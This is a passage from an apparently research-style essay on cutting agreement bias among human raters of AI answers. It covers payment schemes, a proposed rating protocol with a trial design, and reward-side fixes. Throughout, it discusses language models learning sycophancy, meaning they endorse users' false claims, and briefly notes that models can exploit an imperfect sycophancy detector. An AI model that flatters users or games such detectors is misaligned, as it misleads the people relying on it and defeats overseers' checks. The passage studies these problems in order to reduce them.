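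Gao and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. If raters share a signal that is easy to notice, no rule that pays them based only on their reports can guarantee that everyone earns the most when all of them work honestly. For example, students can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance, and a whole class can grade on those without reading. Whether an answer agrees with what a rater already thinks is also easy to notice, usually from its first sentence. Earlier experiments with rules that pay this way had mixed results, and in one of them the participants settled on uninformative reports.

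In a newer rule from Chen and colleagues, each rater ranks several answers and is paid according to how many pairs of answers they put in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Four answers make six pairs, so two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two answers agree on five of the six. Chen and colleagues prove that if the other raters are honest, an honest ranking gives the best chance of reaching any given level of payment, which matters for raters who dislike risk.

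The proof assumes that, for any given true quality of the answers, raters form their impressions independently, and that each rater is more likely to order two answers correctly than incorrectly. It also assumes that a rater's errors don't depend on which answer is which. Agreement bias violates these assumptions, because raters who share a belief make the same mistakes on the same items, always in favour of the answer that agrees with them. An unbiased rater whose peers mostly share the belief would lose money by being right. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on simulated rankings and a dataset of people's sushi preferences, but not on raters who were paid under it. *Carrot and Stick*, a related 2024 proposal for single comparisons, also used sushi data, along with data from the music site Last.fm.

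### Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids paying people to follow the majority. Each person answers a question and estimates what percentage of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

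Suppose 60% of raters choose a flattering answer and predict that 90% of people will do the same. The other 40% choose a correction and predict that only 35% will do so. The geometric mean of all raters' predictions for the correction is about 16.5%. Its actual share is 40%, so it scores ln(0.40/0.165), or about 0.88. The flattering answer has a mean prediction of 79% and scores −0.28, so raters who chose the correction earn more.

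In theory, raters earn more by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who prefers the correction thinks corrections are more popular than the rest of the group supposes, so she expects her answer to be surprisingly common. The proof assumes a large group whose members all start from the same prior belief and update it by Bayes' rule. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, concede that no real survey is likely to satisfy these assumptions, and they tested whether the method works anyway.

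In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had invented 24 of these. In some groups, the third with the best truth-serum scores earned $25 each. In the others, a random third earned $25, and everyone read a request to answer honestly. People in the truth-serum groups claimed to recognise fewer invented items and about as many real ones, even when the researchers also offered 10 cents for every item claimed as recognised. They also took longer, an average of 7 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds.

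Claiming to know an invented term makes a person look well read, so payment can evidently compete with the appeal of a flattering answer. But people can usually tell whether they recognise a term, so those who falsely claim to know one resemble the partisans who knew the unemployment figure and held it back. In this literature, a truthful answer reports what the person really thinks after some care, whether or not it is correct. A rater who sincerely finds an unwelcome answer weak is therefore being truthful when she marks it down.

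The truth serum therefore removes one cause of biased ratings, the wish to go along with the others, but it doesn't correct the raters' own bias and can even reward it. In the example above, the correction scored well because its supporters knew they were outnumbered and the majority didn't realise how many people disagreed. If the labels are swapped, so that the 40% hold a false belief they know to be unpopular, the false answer scores 0.88.

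The rule is also demanding for raters, who must predict other people's choices on every comparison. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many mechanisms proposed since 2004 and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### Answering the same question twice

The firm can reward self-consistency by showing a rater some items twice and paying for the same answer both times. This requires no expert or other raters. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a rater who reads an item gives the same answer twice with probability 1 − δ/2, where the small number δ allows for honest changes of mind. A rater who doesn't read it matches half the time. If the rater reads an item with probability η, the overall chance of a match is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

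With δ at 0.1 and a payment of 10 cents per match, a rater who reads everything earns $9.50 on a hundred repeated items, one who reads 80% earns $8.60, and one who guesses throughout earns $5.00. The 70/30 splits that ruin expert matching are not a problem here, because each rater only has to agree with herself, so the team recommends the method for matters of taste.

The team then asks how the firm should base pay on the number of matches. The firm announces a payment rule, and the rater, who dislikes both effort and uncertain income, decides how much attention to give. If the firm could see η directly, it could pay exactly enough for the level of care it wanted. It sees only the matches, which depend partly on luck, and the researchers measure how much worse off the firm is without that information.

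They compare a two-level bonus, which pays the rater a fixed extra sum for reaching a set number of matches, with linear pay, which pays the same amount for every match. Both approach the ideal as the number of repeated items, n, grows, but the firm's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay and only 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Going from 30 repeated items to 300 cuts the loss to about a tenth under linear pay and about a quarter under the bonus. No other form of contract can improve on the linear rate.

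The bonus does worse because a rater who is comfortably above the threshold earns almost nothing from more care, so she eases off until she is only slightly above it. She may then miss the bonus through bad luck, and the firm must pay her more on average to accept that risk. Linear pay has no threshold to aim for, and good and bad luck on individual items largely cancel out. This result depends on the rater's dislike of risk. If she cared only about her average pay, a firm could in principle reach the ideal with any number of repeated items by making pay depend steeply enough on the matches.

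These are theorems and simulations, some of which use real preference datasets. The team did not pay raters under either contract. Beck and colleagues' bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no effect, but it was a different kind of scheme because a reviewer's chance of winning depended on how well the others did.

The model assumes that a rater either reads or flips a coin, and it has no term for agreement bias. If a rater who isn't reading instead picks the answer she already agrees with, she matches herself every time. The chance of a match becomes 1 − ηδ/2, which falls as she reads more. With δ at 0.1, she earns $9.50 per hundred repeats for reading everything and $10.00 for reading nothing. Linear pay would push her towards the bias more efficiently than a bonus would.

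### Items where the truth is unwelcome

All of these rules can reward effort under the right conditions, but effort reduces agreement bias only if careful reading changes the rater's choice. A rater may read an unwelcome answer closely and still mark it down, as people did with the uncongenial studies in the psychological experiments. Only the check items in the second row of the table, where the better answer contradicts the rater's view, cost a biased rater the whole payment.

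*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes having two models, one known to be better than the other, answer the same prompt. A user's choice between the answers indicates how reliable that user's other choices are. The paper uses this signal to filter and weight data from unpaid users, but a firm could also base raters' pay on it. The effect on agreement bias would depend on the two models. A rater who prefers agreeable answers would score well if the better model is also the more agreeable one, and poorly if the weaker model is.

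The items have to contradict the rater's own belief as well as the user's, so the firm needs to know or guess what each rater thinks. They also need a settled answer, so they can be factual claims but not disputed moral questions. As in the surveys, payment will probably do little to change the choice of a rater who is sure the false claim is true.

A firm should not use only items where the better answer contradicts the rater's view. Raters would soon learn to choose the contradicting answer without reading, and the data would then have the opposite bias. If the better answer agrees with the rater's view in half the items, a rater who always picks the agreeing answer, or always picks the contradicting one, will earn the payment half the time, the same as by guessing.

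## A rating protocol that uses the three methods, and how to test it

No published trial seems to have tried accountability, accuracy payments and self-affirmation together on preference raters. The separate findings are still enough to design a rating session, identify which parts of it are guesswork, and calculate how large an improvement would have to be to change the model a company trains.

### What a partial reduction achieves

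In most of the survey experiments, payment removed between a fifth and a half of the partisan bias, so a company should expect it to reduce raters' bias but not eliminate it. In a simple model of the effect, a rater compares an answer that agrees with one of her beliefs and an answer that contradicts it. She prefers the agreeing answer with probability σ(Δq + b), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which is also used in the Bradley–Terry reward model. Δq is the quality of the agreeing answer minus the quality of the other, and b is her agreement bias, both in points of reward score.

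With the invented values Δq = −0.5 and b = 0.8, the agreeing answer is worse, and an unbiased rater would choose it 37.8% of the time. The biased rater chooses it 57.4% of the time, because σ(−0.5 + 0.8) = σ(0.3) = 0.574. The table shows what happens as her bias shrinks.

| Cut in bias | b | Worse answer wins (%) | Its lead in reward score | Agreeing answers after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
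| None | 0.80 | 57.4 | 0.30 | 65.8 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 51.5 | 0.06 | 36.6 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 50.0 | 0.00 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 47.5 | −0.10 | 20.6 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 37.8 | −0.50 | 3.4 |

For the last column, I started with a model that agrees with the user's false claim in 30% of its answers and applied the idealised formula that Shapira and colleagues analyse. In this formula, training multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward score and β is the strength of the optimisation. I set β to 5 and gave all agreeing answers one score and all corrections another.

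A 30% cut leaves the worse answer with a narrow majority, and the better answer wins only if the cut exceeds 37.5%. But the 30% cut removes four fifths of the worse answer's lead in reward score, and the trained model agrees with the false claim 36.6% of the time instead of 65.8%. A company that collects many ratings of each pair and keeps only the majority verdict would lose most of this benefit, because the worse answer still wins the vote.

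How far the bias must fall to reverse a majority depends on how close the two answers are in quality. With b at 0.8, the bias has to fall by more than 87.5% if the agreeing answer is only slightly worse (Δq = −0.1). If that answer is much worse (Δq = −1), the correction wins even with the bias at full strength. A 30% cut in the bias changes the winner only where the quality gap is between 0.56 and 0.8 points.

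Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this. For a given prompt, they pair every agreeing answer with every correction and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. In the example above, the log-odds are Δq + b. Mild optimisation makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt if the average is positive, and less sycophantic if it is negative. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent the raters' preferences exactly.

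An average of log-odds can differ from a count of wins. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections and prefer it 60% of the time against nine of them and 2% of the time against the tenth. It wins 54% of the comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.02), because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. So raters who firmly reject flattery when the correction is excellent can keep a model from learning to flatter, even if they slightly prefer flattery elsewhere. Under strong optimisation, however, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate, even when corrections score better on average.

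The team also measured how often real reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A rating protocol that moves a prompt from one group to the other therefore changes whether training pushes the model toward or away from sycophancy.

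### Why more raters do not help

Companies can average out careless mistakes by collecting more ratings, but not a bias that many raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show how to calculate the effect of a bias other than defensiveness. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain, for example after hours of distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the average preference for that answer rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a preference that should be 50% becomes 53%.

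That formula does not include the number of raters. The margin of error on an average of 100 ratings is large enough to hide a 3-point shift, but with 100,000 ratings the same shift could be mistaken for a precise measurement of what people prefer. A perfectly fitted reward model would turn it into a reward lead of 0.12 points for the comforting answer, and training at β = 5 would multiply the odds of that answer by about 1.8.

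Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that the shift persists even if every rating is independent, so it does not require raters to influence one another or work under the same conditions. Correlation between ratings is a separate problem because it reduces the amount of information in the data. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings in the same cluster, their ratings contain about as much information as 48 independent ratings.

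Their paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan but reports no test. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts, and nobody has measured how strongly preference raters' judgments correlate with one another. The planned pilot study would check whether their measures of emotional tone work on three versions of one open model, but it could not show that strain had changed any ratings.

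The arithmetic still applies to shared beliefs, and it shows why the choice of raters matters. Suppose half the raters hold the false belief and half hold the opposite one, with the same bias of 0.8. The believers choose the worse answer 57.4% of the time and the others 21.4%. The average is 39.4%, close to the 37.8% for unbiased raters, and cutting everyone's bias by 30% lowers it only to 38.6%. The three methods would therefore help most when raters lean the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters for a related reason, but mixing raters cannot cancel a misconception that nearly everyone holds.

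### One rating session

The session described here has 70 comparisons, ten of which are check items. About a week earlier, raters answer a survey of their opinions on the topics involved, so that the company knows which answers in the comparisons will contradict each rater's views. Beck and colleagues left a week between their survey of attitudes to AI and the task so that the questions would not influence the work. Workers may reasonably object to telling an employer their politics, so an outside firm should hold the survey answers.

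At the start of the session, raters can either spend ten minutes writing about a value that matters to them, for the same hourly pay, or go straight to the ratings. The list of values leaves out politics, religion and anything else that the comparisons touch on. The exercise comes first because affirmation seems to work only if it precedes the defensive response.

The exercise is optional because of a study by Silverman, Logel and Cohen (2013), *Self-affirmation as a deliberate coping strategy*. According to Evans's University of Colorado article about the study, *Unless it’s coerced, self-affirmation actually works*, the exercise helped when people chose it freely but lost its benefit when the researchers told people about that benefit and then required them to do it. Silverman suggests that people who hear that they need the exercise wonder whether something is wrong with them.

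That study was about coping with stress, and nobody has shown that a voluntary exercise makes people judge unwelcome evidence more fairly. This part of the session has the weakest support of the four, since the pooled effect on health warnings was small and the political experiments found no effect.

An employer could avoid the problem of awareness by hiding the exercise. Sherman and colleagues found that people who unscrambled sentences with an affirming theme showed the usual effects without knowing they had been affirmed. But the company would be secretly manipulating its workers, and the finding comes from two small studies by the same team. An honest, optional exercise is easier to defend, even if it works less well.

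Next, before the rater sees any comparisons, the company tells her that she will have to explain some of her ratings to a reviewer, that it will pick these ratings at random afterwards, and that the reviewer wants to know how she reached her judgment. It does not tell her the reviewer's opinions. The timing follows Tetlock's murder trial experiment, and the rest follows the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock set out for useful accountability. Applying this work to agreement bias is an extrapolation.

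For each comparison, the rater writes down the main weakness of each answer before recording her choice. This requirement is the same whichever answer she prefers. If she had to give reasons only for choosing the unwelcome answer, she would have an incentive to choose the other. Beck and colleagues' reviewers similarly rejected fewer suggestions when a rejection meant extra work. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites several survey studies in which respondents gave wrong answers to shorten the questionnaire.

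The same paper reports that the layout of a task can change ratings even when the effort is equal. Annotators who judged tweets for hate speech and offensive language on one screen found offensive language in 40.0% of them, compared with 33.8% when the two questions were arranged differently. A company that adds a box for reasons should therefore expect the box itself to change the ratings somewhat, whatever its effect on defensiveness.

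Writing the weaknesses before choosing is meant to keep raters from defending a choice they have already made. Tetlock's group found in 1989 that students who had already marked an opinion used their thinking time to defend it. Those students were giving their views on public policy, so this step is also an extrapolation. Asking for a weakness in both answers is meant to prompt pre-emptive self-criticism directly, and it is an extrapolation too.

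Finally, the rater earns a fixed sum for each check item she gets right. The better answer contradicts her own belief in half of these items, so always picking the answer she agrees with earns no more than guessing. She learns about both the pay and the reviewer at the start. The main evidence for this step is the headline experiments, in which paid people became more likely to believe true news that favored the other side. It is unknown whether this result carries over to comparisons of long AI answers, and the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered to reviewers of AI output had no consistent effect.

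### Where the protocol could fail

Raters work for the developer and can often guess what it wants. They read its rating guidelines and will learn more each week from reviewers' comments. Even if they don't know the reviewers' views at first, they may by the end of the month. They may then lean towards the reasoning their reviewers like, as the advertising staff in Brown's experiment did with their supervisors. A company could rotate reviewers with different opinions and tell them to comment on the reasoning but never on the verdict. No study described here tested whether that prevents raters from working out what their audience thinks.

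Raters may also favor disagreement too much. If they work out that the company is worried about flattery, their safest choice is the answer that corrects the user, whether or not the user is wrong. Because all raters receive the same notice, they would share this bias, and averaging their ratings would not remove it. The only protection is to measure the bias with comparisons in which the answer that agrees with the user is better.

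Written reasons are likely to become routine. After several hundred comparisons, a rater will have a few stock phrases ("less detailed", "somewhat one-sided") that fit almost any answer, or she will have a chatbot write her reasons. Tetlock and Mellers warned that process accountability can become a ritual, but no experiment seems to have followed raters long enough to show how quickly this happens. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of the comparisons would keep them from becoming routine as quickly and would save time. The rater should see the request before she chooses, or she will only defend a choice she has already made.

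The evidence on repeated affirmation is mixed. *Leveraging Self-Affirmation to Improve Behavior Change* tested a phone app that encouraged people to eat more fruit and vegetables. Only the group that did an affirmation at the start and a booster later differed significantly from the rest, so the exercise does not simply wear off with repetition. But the study measured diet, not judgment, and a significant result in one group and not in another does not prove that the two groups differ.

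*A Factorial Randomized Controlled Trial of Implementation-Intention-Based Self-Affirmation Interventions*, by contrast, found no effect in adults with the skin disease psoriasis. One explanation its researchers offer is that open or repeated exercises make people aware of the purpose, and that they may then think about their stress instead of their values. A rater who is offered the exercise every morning will know its purpose. It might be better to offer it rarely, before batches of comparisons that are likely to be uncomfortable.

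Check items need a settled answer. Of the seven labels that Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave to users' claims, only "valid" and "invalid" mark claims that clearly have one. The others are partially valid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. So payment for accuracy covers factual questions but leaves out abortion, religion and family quarrels, where defensiveness may be strongest. Raters may learn to be careful on items that look checkable and to follow their feelings on the rest.

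On value-laden questions, raters may also have no settled view to defend. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a company has to check whether a rating reflects a genuine preference before deciding how to combine it with other ratings.

The protocol doesn't cover ordinary users who rate their own chats. A company can't survey their beliefs, make them justify a thumbs-up to a reviewer, or pay them for the right answer to a personal question. Yet they may be the most biased raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater then always shares the user's misconceptions. The conjecture fits the large gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena's users on invalid moral claims, but nobody has tested it by having both the writers of prompts and strangers rate answers to the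 same prompts. If it is right, sending users' conversations to independent raters would help more than any notice or bonus, although users would have to consent to strangers reading them.

### The missing trial

A 2 × 2 × 2 factorial experiment could test the three methods at once. Each rater would be randomly assigned to receive or not receive the offer of the values exercise, the notice about the reviewer, and pay for check items, making eight groups. Beck and colleagues used the same structure. Raters who do not get check-item pay should get a fixed amount equal to the average bonus, so that average pay is the same across groups and only what it depends on differs.

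For each prompt, the researchers would prepare one answer that endorses a claim and one that corrects it, matched in length, tone and layout, and experts would confirm which is right. Of the 60 comparisons that are not check items, the right answer would contradict the rater's belief in 20 and agree with it in 20, and the other 20 would concern topics on which she has no view. The last set would show whether the methods make raters more careful in general. The set in which the right answer agrees with the rater's belief would show whether the methods make raters too critical of answers they agree with.

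Showing each pair to believers and non-believers lets the researchers separate bias from quality. In the earlier example, believers choose the endorsing answer 57.4% of the time and non-believers 21.4%. The log-odds are 0.3 and −1.3, so b is half the difference, 0.8. This assumes that both groups are equally biased. The estimate also counts sincere belief as bias, because this kind of trial can't distinguish the two. The developer mainly needs to know how much of b the methods remove, and whatever remains may well be sincere.

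To detect a fall from 57.4% to 51.5% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 1,100 independent comparisons. The formula is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)², which gives 7.85 × 0.494 / 0.00353. A fall of this size is an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations, a little smaller than the pooled effect of self-affirmation on accepting health warnings. If the methods cut the bias by only 15%, each group would need about 4,400 comparisons.

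Comparisons by one rater are not independent, because a rater who favours her own side once will probably do it again. The number of comparisons needed must therefore be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of relevant comparisons per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 2,150 comparisons from 108 raters. Asking each rater for more comparisons helps little. With 100 each, the multiplier is almost 6, and the group needs about 6,500 comparisons from 65 raters. Beck and colleagues planned for a multiplier of 1.25, but their participants were checking emissions tables and had no beliefs that would make their errors consistent. The researchers also need a wide range of claims, perhaps a hundred or more, or the result may depend on a few odd topics.

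The required sample size depends on the question. To measure each method's average effect, the researchers can compare all the raters who received it with all those who did not, so 1,100 independent comparisons on each side are enough for all three methods. To compare the full protocol with no treatment, they need 1,100 in each of those two groups. To test whether two methods strengthen or weaken each other's effects, they need about four times the total sample that an average effect of the same size requires.

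Making all eight groups large enough for the second purpose would take about 860 raters. If each comparison takes three minutes and raters earn $15 an hour, the wages come to about $45,000 before bonuses and reviewers' time.

Because the exercise is optional, people who choose to write about their values may already be more open-minded. The researchers should therefore compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not, whether or not they accepted. If only 60% accept, the measured effect will be 60% of the effect on those who do the exercise, and the sample has to be almost three times as large to detect it. The researchers should also record how many raters quit in each group, since raters who dislike justifying themselves may quit if they have a reviewer.

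Ratings are only an intermediate result, and the effect of the three methods on trained models is still untested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the preferences in three datasets but trained no model on them. The trial should train a separate reward model on each group's data, starting from the same model and using the same prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) made a similar comparison of reward models trained on data from three ways of organising human annotation. The gain was smallest when annotators saw only the conversation and two answers. Adding information such as the task category and guidelines gave a gain of 1.1 points, and the full procedure, in which annotators could also use search engines and other AI models, gave 3.2.

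Before that comparison, the researchers trained reward models on three similar subsets of the data, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points for reasons unrelated to the method. A trial of the protocol should therefore train several reward models per group on resampled data and look for differences larger than the usual variation. Two thousand comparisons are few for this purpose, so the trial may need to pool groups or collect more.

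The reward models should be tested as Shapira and colleagues did, by measuring the share of prompts on which endorsements of a false claim score higher than corrections. The usual test, how well a reward model predicts ratings left out of its training, would be misleading here. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, if those ratings come from the same raters, they contain the same bias, and a reward model that has learned the bias will score well.

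### Leaving the raters' motives alone

Several alternatives don't try to change the raters. A company could hide the user's opinion from them. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) mentions work in which researchers rewrote a user's assertion as a neutral question before a language model answered it, which reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent with raters. It would stop them from siding with the user out of sympathy, but a rater who holds the same belief would still prefer answers that endorse it. The answers would need editing too, because a reply that begins "You're right" reveals the user's opinion.

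Another approach corrects the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a simple classifier to recognise signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when it found them. Optimising for the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic. If all endorsements have one score and all corrections another, the penalty equals the difference between the two scores, which is 0.30 in the table's first row and 0.06 after a 30% cut in bias. The model would then still agree with the false claim in 30% of its answers, the same share as before training.

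This is easier than changing how hundreds of people work and doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, but it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement, and that training against an imperfect detector rewards the model for exploiting the detector's mistakes. The method also needs a way to tell when the user is wrong, or it will penalize correct answers. Their own correction is still a theoretical result.

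*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the reward easier to inspect by building it from a weighted list of named behaviours. The researchers fitted the weights to the preferences of a Gemma model that had been given written principles discouraging sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy still came out positive. Because they could see this weight, they could change it to a penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model's feedback on a text still depended on whether the user had said they liked it, but less than the comparison models' feedback did.

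Since those preferences came from an AI model, replacing human raters with AI judges does not by itself solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show one way it can arise. They picked 20 admirable values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, had a language model write scoring rules for each, and trained small models on those rules. The rule for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and the rule for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. Models trained under rules that stressed the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% under rules that stressed the opposite and 37.9% under neutral rules. For supportiveness alone, the gap was 6 percentage points. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions.

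Companies can also rebalance the data they already have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user seems to disagreement, and the subject, then reweighting them so that the reward for agreement is not concentrated where the user needed correcting. Raters favoured agreeable answers more when the user seemed closed to disagreement, so those conversations are an obvious place to start. But if nearly every rater got a certain kind of claim wrong, reweighting can't supply the missing good judgments, and giving those ratings less weight only leaves the reward model with little to learn from.

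Neither these remedies nor any rating protocol would fix sycophancy that arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a short profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average.

The penalties also miss a form of agreement bias that a rating protocol could reduce. If a user asks, without giving an opinion, whether immigrants commit more crime, and most raters believe that immigrants do, the raters will favour an answer that says yes. Because the user took no position, a detector that looks for agreement with the user finds nothing to penalise, and hiding the user's opinion has no effect. To correct this, a company has to choose raters with different beliefs, help raters look up the answer, or give them a reason to judge an unwelcome answer fairly.
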